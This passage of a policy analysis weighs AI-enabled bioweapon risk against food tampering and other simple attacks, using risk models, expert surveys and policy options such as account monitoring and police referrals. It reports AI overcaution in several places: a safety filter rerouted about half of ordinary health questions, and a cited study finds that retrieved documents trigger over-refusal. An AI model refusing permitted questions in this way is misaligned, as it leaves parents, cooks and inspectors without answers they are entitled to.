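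| Chance that the virus starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

(Righetti's summary table labels the third row as the share who would be stopped, but the calculation treats it as the share who would succeed.)

The bracketed figures are for a hypothetical AI system that enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus and helps them write a plan that expert judges consider satisfactory. In this hypothetical case, nobody adds safeguards in response. Models from mid-2025 showed no such effect in the largest public laboratory trial.

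With this system, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Risk grows more slowly than the number of capable people because most of the additional people have less training, and Righetti thinks such people are less likely to try.

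Part of the increase comes from an assumption about motive, whereas laboratory trials measure only skill. Righetti reasons that people who expect to succeed are more likely to try, and so doubles the rate of attempts among everyone except the biologists. If 10 per cent of graduates could make a virus and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year, but they would exceed 100,000 if the graduates' rate of attempts also rose to one per million.

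The 90 per cent range is 146 to 35,000 deaths a year without the AI system and 1,200 to 305,000 with it. Both estimates depend on most of the same uncertain inputs, so the overlap between the ranges doesn't mean that the system might make no difference, and the sevenfold ratio should be more reliable than either total.

Righetti's headline figures are also medians, whereas expected harm is an average, which can differ greatly from the median when a few outcomes are enormous. Multiplying the 0.15 per cent chance by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, almost twice the headline figure of 2,000. If the simulated results follow a log-normal curve, as skewed quantities often do, the averages would be about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths without the AI system and 58,000 with it.

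### Which inputs experts dispute

Six subject-matter experts and five "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their combined medians were close to Righetti's, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 a year to 8,000. But the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. The six experts' medians alone rose from 5,000 to 7,000, an increase of 2,000 deaths, which is a sixth of Righetti's 12,000.

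Intent is the most uncertain input. Past cases involving CBRN weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts a year per million people, and recorded plots against American presidents suggested about 0.1. Survey forecasts for science and engineering graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100, and Righetti thought some of the highest forecasts came from people who had misread the question.

The experts Righetti interviewed mostly agreed that the motive is exceptionally rare, but some thought one attempt in a generation was plausible. Terrorists usually want attention more than the largest possible death toll, and a contagious disease would also kill their own supporters. But followers of a few extremist ideologies welcome indiscriminate death, and a person acting alone has fewer allies to protect.

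Public records may also miss most attempts. For one toxin, they suggest about one attempt every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that there were actually more than ten a year. If the specialists are right, inventories of poisonings probably have similar gaps, so better records could raise the estimates for simple attacks as well as biological ones.

Experts also disagree about whether a virus made by a lone attacker would spread. Forecasters split into two camps, and reviewers thought the probability should depend on the attacker's training, but Righetti used 20 per cent for all attackers. That figure relies heavily on private conversations. Righetti sensibly withholds some of the reasoning as a security precaution, so outsiders can't fully check one of the most important numbers in the model.

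*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a larger survey, reports similar results. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached several hypothetical capabilities. But Righetti drew on this survey when building the model, so the survey does not independently confirm the model's results.

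Forecasters' accuracy has been partly tested once. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5 per cent did. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, although the groups were small.

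The same forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Half of the answers lay between 0.005 and 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. After the forecasters learned the trial's result, their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, but 39 of the 65 who answered again did not lower theirs. That may have been reasonable, because the question included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with how well AI teaches novices.

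### A break-even calculation with assumed numbers

A simpler approach is to calculate how much AI would have to raise the chance of a pandemic to match its effect on simple attacks. The 10 per cent increase and the pandemic death toll of one million in this calculation are assumed rather than estimated.

Brainard and Hunter's inventory gives an average of 17 deaths a year from large or indiscriminate attacks on food. If AI raised that by 10 per cent, it would add 1.7 deaths a year. It would add the same number of expected deaths if it raised the yearly chance of the pandemic by:

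1.7 / 1,000,000 = 1.7 in a million

This is equivalent to one extra pandemic every 590,000 years. Food tampering ranks ahead of pandemics on this measure only if AI raises the pandemic risk by less than that.

The result changes if the category includes all terrorism. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026) counts 5,582 deaths from terrorism in 2025, the lowest figure since 2007. A 10 per cent rise would add 558 deaths, so the break-even probability becomes 558 in a million, or about 1 in 1,800, which is 328 times the figure for food. A narrower version uses only Western countries, where terrorists killed 57 people in 2025, according to the Institute's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026).

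| Category | Deaths a year | Added by a 10% rise | Break-even rise in the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food attacks, without the cult killings | 10 | 1 | 1 in a million |
| Food attacks | 17 | 1.7 | 1.7 in a million |
| Terrorism in the West, 2025 | 57 | 5.7 | 5.7 in a million |
| Terrorism worldwide, 2025 | 5,582 | 558 | 558 in a million |
| Terrorism worldwide, 2015 (the peak year) | 10,882 | 1,088 | 1,088 in a million |

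Righetti's hypothetical AI system would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, about 7,000 times as many as the 1.7 from food. No reasonable adjustment to the food figures would close that gap. The 12,000 deaths are also about 21 times the 558 from terrorism, so safeguards would have to prevent about 95 per cent of them to bring the total down to the terrorism figure. The six experts' medians imply 2,000 extra deaths, and a 36 per cent rise in terrorism would do as much harm.

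Using the wider category may overstate what AI could add. More than half of the deaths from terrorism in 2025 were in the Sahel, a region of Africa where armed groups already have weapons and experienced fighters. Advice from a chatbot seems more likely to help an inexperienced person acting alone. The Institute for Economics & Peace attributes 93 per cent of the deadly attacks in Western countries over five years to people acting alone, but only 57 of the deaths in 2025 were in those countries. The wider category therefore includes more deaths that AI could affect, but AI would probably raise the total by a smaller percentage.

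Terrorism also differs from food tampering in more than scale, because it excludes most of the poisoners in the case reports, who wanted money or revenge. It also excludes many mass shootings. Including ordinary murder would widen the category further. The United States alone has about 13,000 homicides a year, and a 10 per cent rise would bring the break-even point to 1,300 in a million.

Which category to use depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to test if its model helps with food contamination should count only the deaths that such a test might prevent. A developer evaluating a safeguard against planning any kind of violence could count a much larger share.

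### What 272 experts ranked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts about 24 risks, conducted between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

"Weapons & cyberattacks" ranked at or near the top. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, the same as dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers. Experts gave it a 21 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions, and a 12 per cent chance with practical, cost-effective ones. It was the most common choice, at 27 per cent, when they named their three greatest concerns.

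None of this shows whether they were worried about bioweapons or simple attacks, because the category covers malware, autonomous weapons, CBRNE weapons and the use of any weapon to cause mass harm. A bombing, an engineered epidemic and an attack on a power grid all belong in it, and a poisoning might too. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their groupings may hide important distinctions, citing this category as an example. They kept the broad groups because finer ones would have made an already long survey unmanageable.

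The severity scale also gives the same rating to events of very different sizes. "Severe" physical harm runs from mass casualties to a million deaths, so it could include both an attack that killed 200 people and an epidemic that killed 900,000. The Oregon salad-bar attack, which killed nobody, might count only as "minor", the level for moderate to severe injuries without loss of life.

"Catastrophic" harm can mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. One participant argued that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, which would add up to more than $100 billion within five years. Someone who reasoned this way could give the category a high rating without expecting any physical attack. The 21 per cent figure therefore can't confirm Righetti's estimate or support critics of the CBRN focus.

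### Where expected harm is a poor guide

The largest weakness of these estimates is that the crucial probabilities are for events without precedent. If the yearly chance of a lone-attacker epidemic were 0.15 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 50 years would be 93 per cent. If the yearly chance were seven times higher, the chance of seeing none would still be 59 per cent. Fifty years without such an epidemic is therefore weak evidence about which figure is more accurate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, even though there is far more data on cyberattacks than on lone-attacker epidemics.

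Forecasts are also much too imprecise for the break-even test. Parry and colleagues' forecasters lowered their median by 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 in a million, which is nearly 600 times the break-even figure for food. This uncertainty weakens the case for food tampering more than the case for bioweapons. A sceptic who puts food first would have to be confident that AI's effect on pandemic risk is below about two in a million a year, and nobody has evidence that precise. Putting terrorism first is much easier to defend, because it requires believing only that the effect is below about 1 in 1,800.

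Counting deaths also leaves out injuries, fear and economic damage. Injuries probably matter little to the comparison with bioweapons, because Dalziel's inventory records an average of 74 a year from food attacks, and an epidemic would injure survivors too. Economic damage could matter more. Righetti values each death at about $8.75 million. At that rate, a food scare that cost $1 billion, an invented figure, would equal 114 deaths, or almost seven years of recorded killings. But $1 billion is only a hundredth of the roughly $100 billion that Righetti attributes to the hypothetical AI system.

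Fear is harder to include because it has no agreed unit. But causing it is the main aim of many extortionists and terrorists, so a measure that excludes it leaves out much of what they are trying to achieve.

The deadliest scenarios can also dominate estimates of expected harm. If the imagined pandemic kills a billion people instead of a million, the break-even figure for worldwide terrorism falls from 1 in 1,800 to about 1 in 1.8 million. Anyone could make bioweapons look worse by imagining a larger catastrophe, unless they also had to show how much less likely it is. The forecasters Righetti surveyed thought that human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the history of natural epidemics implies.

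The most extreme events are the main reason to worry about engineered epidemics, so ignoring them would also be a mistake. A reasonable compromise is to calculate the result with and without them. Leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths divides the average toll by roughly 2.5 to 4. The gap between bioweapons and food tampering is far too large for this to change that comparison. But dividing the experts' estimate of 2,000 extra deaths by four gives 500, slightly fewer than a 10 per cent rise in terrorism would cause.

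## Ways to set priorities, and their costs

Ranking harms by expected deaths puts engineered epidemics far ahead of food tampering, but it doesn't settle how AI developers should divide their effort. Some measures against simple attacks have few downsides, while others would inconvenience millions of people who only want to know whether their food is safe.

### The case for more attention to simple attacks

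Brobst argued in Breaking Defense in September 2026 that conventional attacks kill far more people than CBRN attacks, and that bombings have often killed more than the deadliest chemical attack. He wants AI companies to give conventional threats "a similar level of importance" to CBRN, which would mean hiring specialists in terrorism and conventional weapons and reviewing how probable each threat is. He also wants them to help police and intelligence agencies find accounts used for illicit activities. He considers stronger safeguards on conventional weapons the most important step, particularly safeguards against translating technical manuals and designing replacement parts.

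The number of deaths is a weak argument by itself, because a developer can prevent only the deaths that its model would add. On the earlier assumptions, a 10 per cent rise in terrorism would kill 558 more people a year, compared with 12,000 for biological attacks in Righetti's central estimate and 2,000 in the expert reviewers' estimate. If developers divided their effort in proportion to those figures, conventional attacks would get between 4 and 22 per cent of it. This rule is crude, since effort should go where it prevents the most harm, but it suggests that giving conventional attacks equal importance is too much and that a "relative dearth" of work on them may be too little.

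Another reply is that AI adds little to attacks people can already carry out. This is mainly about whether attacks succeed, and Brobst is at least as worried that they will become deadlier. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, in which he counts five deaths, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, and attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. If AI turned one attack a year on the scale of San Bernardino into one on the scale of Paris, it would add 116 deaths a year, about 70 times as many as a 10 per cent rise in food attacks would add.

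The comparison doesn't show that AI could do this. By Brobst's own account, both sets of American bombers had written instructions, and the Oklahoma City bombers also had military training. Written advice may be a poor substitute for that training. The study of nearly 400 terrorist groups found that attacks by more experienced groups were no deadlier than those by less experienced ones.

Critics also object that the information is already public. Brobst answers that people are more likely to use information when it is easy to get, and imagines militants who capture a heavy machine gun and use AI to translate the manual. Free translation tools could already do much of that, so AI may add little. But OpenAI has partly accepted his point. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), the company announced in October that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, even when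 the detail is available elsewhere online. The limit applies whatever the user's reason for asking, so it will also restrict historians and journalists.

Companies also have limited staff, and NIST lists scarce expertise among the main difficulties in assessing misuse. This is a good reason not to give every threat equal treatment. Companies could still hire a few terrorism specialists without taking many people away from work on viruses, because most experts on bombings are not experts on viruses. The two kinds of work would compete more directly for money, computing power and the time available before a release.

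Brobst's last argument appeals to the companies' own interests. He warns that a major AI-enabled attack could turn the public against AI and lead to heavy-handed regulation. This could happen even if the attacker would have managed without AI, so companies have a reason to act that doesn't depend on uplift. However, this is not evidence that acting would save lives, and an AI-enabled pandemic would presumably provoke a much stronger reaction.

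Brobst does not discuss contaminated food. His argument applies to it only by analogy, and the analogy is weak because food attacks kill so few people.

### Four options

Developers and governments could track simple attacks as a new category, use one severity threshold for every cause of harm, rely on usage policies and police referrals, or prevent attacks through measures unrelated to AI. They could also combine these options. The options differ most in how many innocent people they affect.

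| Option | Expected harm avoided | Can it be measured? | Burden on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tracked category | Very little for food, possibly hundreds of deaths a year for all conventional attacks | Refusals can, uplift can't yet | High if it leads to broad filters |
| One severity threshold | Very little for food, more for large bombings and shootings | Only with wide uncertainty | Low unless it leads to filters |
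| Usage policies, monitoring and referral | Unknown, but includes attacks of every size | Partly, if companies publish outcomes | Low for most people, severe for the few wrongly reported |
| Prevention outside AI | Small for attacks alone, larger if it also reduces ordinary illness | Illness can, prevented attacks mostly can't | Low, because food companies bear most of the cost |

### A new tracked category

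A developer could add conventional violence, or food tampering alone, to the dangers it tracks under its safety framework. It would then have to test for that danger before each release and add safeguards if a model crossed a threshold. Food tampering alone does not meet OpenAI's five criteria. The case for adding conventional violence is stronger, because a single bombing can kill more than a hundred people.

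The main difficulty is deciding what would count as crossing the threshold. Nobody has agreed on a test of how much a model helps with a simple attack. Measuring how often a model refuses to help would test its safeguards, but a capability threshold is meant to show whether the model needs them.

Safeguards in biology can block many harmless questions. In June 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all questions about biology, which a less capable model answered instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company expected many false alarms but accepted them because misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". The alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months.

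The tail-risk argument reasonably supports this approach for a danger that might kill millions of people. The same approach would be hard to justify for food tampering, where the plausible death toll is far smaller and people probably ask far more innocent questions.

### Who would bear the cost of stricter filters

Advice on keeping food safe relies on many of the same facts as advice on making it dangerous. Parents ask whether something their child swallowed is harmful, farmers ask how long to wait between spraying a crop and harvesting it, and cooks ask which foods become unsafe when stored badly. Staff at poison centres and food inspectors ask more technical questions, which a filter may be more likely to flag. A poisoner could ask similar questions, and usually only the intent would differ.

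The closest evidence on how such a filter would treat these people comes from health questions. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, put 500 common questions to Fable 5 in the four days after its first release. The filter sent 243 of them (48.6 per cent) to the less capable model and cut off another 21 answers partway. Anthropic had said this would affect fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but its figure covered every kind of use, so the two numbers don't contradict each other.

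The filter seems to have reacted to vocabulary. It rerouted 27 of the 30 questions containing the word "cancer", but only one of 55 questions about diagnosis or treatment. It rerouted a question on whether low blood pressure can cause blue lips, but not the same question about high blood pressure. Adiniaev and colleagues caution that wording and medical subject were related in their sample, so they can't say which feature set off the filter.

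Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 95 of the same questions. Only 25 of these were among the 243 that Fable 5 had rerouted, fewer than the 46 expected by chance. If both systems had been detecting real danger, they should have agreed much more often.

These figures describe a filter that Anthropic has since replaced. In August 2026, the company reported that an update had reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85 per cent. If the same reduction applied to the 500 health questions, the updated filter would reroute about 36 of them, or 7 per cent. Anthropic still reroutes toxicology questions that it thinks could serve good or harmful purposes, and toxicology is the subject closest to poison centres' work.

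Rerouting a question to a second model is milder than refusing it because the user may still get a good answer, though Adiniaev and colleagues did not record what the second model did. Rerouting works for biology because the second model is worse at difficult biology. It would give little protection against simple attacks, because almost any model can give simple advice. A filter against food tampering would therefore have to refuse outright, and a user whose harmless question was flagged by mistake would get no answer.

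Research on other models also finds that models that refuse more harmful questions tend to refuse more harmless ones. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models refuse biological questions, cites a test of 32 models in which the two refusal rates were strongly correlated. It also cites work in which a different training method reduced unnecessary refusals without making the model less safe, so developers can improve the trade-off.

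Models may be particularly prone to refusing harmless questions about documents. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, studied systems that look up documents before answering. They found that harmful text in those documents could make a model refuse a harmless medical or chemical question. A food inspector who asks an AI model to summarise reports of past contamination could easily be refused for the same reason.

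Developers could loosen safeguards for some professionals. Anthropic already does this for life scientists through a verification programme, and a poison centre or inspection agency could join something similar. This would not help parents and home cooks, who have no credentials to show and may need an answer quickly.

The safeguards that Brobst cares about most would burden fewer people. Few people need a translated manual for a heavy machine gun, and their questions don't resemble ordinary questions about food. A narrow filter on military equipment could therefore be worthwhile even if it prevented only a few attacks, though it wouldn't prevent food tampering.

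### One threshold for every cause of harm

Under a single severity threshold, a developer would assess any way its model might contribute to, for example, 50 deaths, whatever the weapon. This would end the inconsistency of counting a chemical attack as catastrophic but not a bombing that kills as many people. It would still leave out nearly all food tampering, even the 2002 attack in China that killed 38 people.

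*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) supports a broader approach. It warns that concentrating on misuse of advanced capabilities can lead developers to neglect present hazards, and it recommends considering likelihood as well as severity. Its own list adds harms such as discrimination and economic disruption to the usual categories but leaves out conventional physical attacks, so a broader approach doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at them.

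A threshold based on single incidents also ignores frequency. It would count one attack that killed 60 people, but not 20 attacks that killed ten each. Developers could avoid this by setting the threshold at 50 expected additional deaths per year. A 10 per cent rise in terrorism would add 11 times that many deaths, while a 10 per cent rise in food attacks would add 1.7, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

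The weakness of this version is that it requires an estimate of expected deaths. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for rare or new catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. Attacks with guns and bombs are common enough to count, but nobody has measured AI's contribution to them. Developers use capability thresholds partly because a model's abilities are easier to test than its effect on the world.

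A common threshold would not by itself burden ordinary users, since it only determines what a company studies. It would probably work best as a screening rule that requires companies to explain why they left a harm out.

### Monitoring accounts and telling the police

Usage policies already forbid help with violence on any scale, so companies could do more about simple attacks without changing their safety frameworks. They can look at a user's behaviour over time instead of blocking a whole subject, so a cook can ask about spoiled food without being refused.

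OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which automated systems flag worrying activity and trained reviewers read it in context. The reviewers may dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for deeper investigation. Users can appeal bans. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to other people.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as support. It has not said how many referrals led to arrests, how many involved threats against a particular person or whether the number of referrals is rising.

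Some referrals lead to convictions. A South Korean news report, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (Park, 2026), describes a Florida man who repeatedly told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted local investigators. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said the man had never owned the guns he claimed to have, so it is unclear whether the referral prevented a murder.

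A Brazilian case shows how a referral can harm the person reported. Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators couldn't see whether the chatbot had encouraged him.

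The possible benefit of referrals is large compared with that of any measure aimed only at food. OpenAI's quarterly figure amounts to about 800 referrals a year. If one in 100 prevented a killing (an invented proportion), they would save eight lives a year, almost as many as are lost worldwide to recorded food attacks outside cults.

False alarms are hard to avoid because so few users are dangerous. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, gives ChatGPT 800 million weekly users. Suppose that one in a million is planning violence, and that an automated system detects 90 per cent of these people but also flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

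share of flagged users who are dangerous = 720 / (720 + 800,000) ≈ 0.09%

Only about one flagged user in 1,100 would be planning violence. The others could include novelists, people with violent fantasies, and researchers testing the chatbot. Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but only by reading private conversations. According to the same article in The Star, OpenAI worries about the distress a police interview can cause someone who poses no threat.

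Privacy groups have focused on what police demand from companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that chat logs are as personal as email and that police should need a warrant to get them. A warrant requirement doesn't limit what a company volunteers, and companies may now volunteer data more often than police request it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and another 28 emergency requests. In the third quarter, OpenAI made referrals to police at more than twice the monthly rate of both kinds of request combined.

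US law generally stops technology companies from disclosing private conversations without a judge's permission, but allows exceptions for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Brobst wants companies to look for suspicious accounts, even when no single exchange breaks the terms of use. These cases often wouldn't qualify as emergencies, so his proposal would be legally harder to carry out than OpenAI's current practice. It would also be more intrusive.

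In the New York Times article that The Star reprinted, Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, said that lawmakers should make chatbot companies file reports of suspicious activity, as banks do. He thinks OpenAI is reluctant to volunteer evidence that makes its product look bad. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, replied that compulsory reporting could turn companies into agents of the government and make their investigations unconstitutional searches. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warned that more reports might overwhelm the police.

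The number of reports could be large. US law already requires companies to report child exploitation material, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Threats of violence take more judgement to recognise than illegal images do. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, proposes compulsory reports for clear threats and an independent expert panel for difficult cases. That seems better than requiring companies to report everything suspicious, although according to the article, the proposal might not have resolved a case like Tumbler Ridge.

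This option is weaker against food tampering than against shootings, because a poisoner who asks a few practical questions and mentions no victim gives reviewers little to notice. Its overall value should be easier to judge in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish the first of its twice-yearly safety reports. Rijo notes that the company has not promised to include bans or referrals by country. The most useful figures would be how many referrals led to charges and how many people the police cleared.

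### Prevention outside AI

Food defence works whether or not an attacker has used AI, because it doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. In the earlier model of a successful attack, if perfect advice raises knowledge from 0.9 to 1, a 10 per cent reduction in access cancels the effect, and it also helps against attackers who have never used a chatbot.

The main American measure is FDA's *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* (2016), a rule that requires companies to write a food defence plan assessing where a facility is vulnerable, put protective measures in place, and check that they work. The rule covers businesses with more than $10 million in annual sales, according to FDA's *Summary*, and exempts some low-risk work on small farms. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, cites an annual cost of about $13,000 for a company with one facility and 100 employees.

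The FDA could not put a value on the rule's benefits, so it calculated how many attacks the rule would have to prevent to justify its costs. FDA's *FSMA Intentional Adulteration FRIA*, its final impact analysis, gives three answers:

| Size of the attacks prevented | Number the rule must prevent to break even |
|---|---|
| Similar to past attacks in the United States | 28 to 48 a year |
| Similar to major accidental outbreaks | One or two a year |
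| Catastrophic, with thousands of deaths | One every 270 to 470 years |

Past attacks were too rare to justify the rule's cost. Brainard and Hunter found only 53 food attacks in the United States and Canada in almost 70 years. The case for the rule therefore depends on preventing catastrophes. It breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of one by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

According to Food Safety News, FDA economist Richard Bruns told a public meeting on the proposed rule that "in most years, the economic benefit of this rule will be zero." He estimated that preventing one catastrophic attack would be worth $130 billion, while the rule would cost a total of $370 million a year. Food regulators thus rely on the same kind of tail-risk argument that AI developers use for pandemics, and they face the same difficulty, because the inventories contain no attack on food of that size.

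A rule for factories also does not cover the settings where most people have died. Brainard and Hunter found that food supplied by relatives, volunteers, fellow members of a religious group or caterers was involved in 78 of the 140 attacks in which somebody swallowed the contaminant, and accounted for 1,024 of the 1,171 deaths. All other settings account for 147 deaths, or about two a year worldwide.

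By contrast, 61 of the 84 threats and plots that came to nothing targeted manufacturers or shops. Commercial security may explain this, but it may also be that many of the threats came from extortionists, who often do not intend to poison anyone.

Evidence on tamper-evident packaging consists mostly of individual cases. Seals did not prevent the poisonings of 1986, four years after the first Tylenol killings. But in the HiPP case of 2026, the packaging worked as intended when an Austrian customer reported a jar that looked tampered with. Seals cost shoppers almost nothing and don't require anyone to read their conversations, so they are easy to justify even if they prevent few deaths.

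Outbreak surveillance and recalls limit the harm after food has been contaminated. In Michigan in 2003, customers' complaints led a supermarket to recall its beef before anyone knew that an employee had contaminated it. In the analysis of its food tracing rule, the FDA predicts that better records of where food has been will make recalls faster and more precise, but a faster recall helps only if people have not yet eaten the food.

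The American government doesn't yet know how well its food safety rules work. GAO has recommended that the FDA set up a process to assess whether the rules have helped to prevent illness, and the health department agreed. The FDA had completed 41 of the 46 other requirements that GAO identified in the 2011 food safety law, and the five still unfinished included its guidance on protecting food from tampering. In January 2025, GAO also found that the agency had missed its legal targets for inspections.

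Surveillance and recalls have a large advantage over the adulteration rule, because they also protect people from accidents and fraud. If better surveillance prevented 1 per cent of the estimated 5,000 American deaths a year from food-borne illness, it would save 50 lives a year, about three times the average annual number of deaths from recorded food attacks worldwide.
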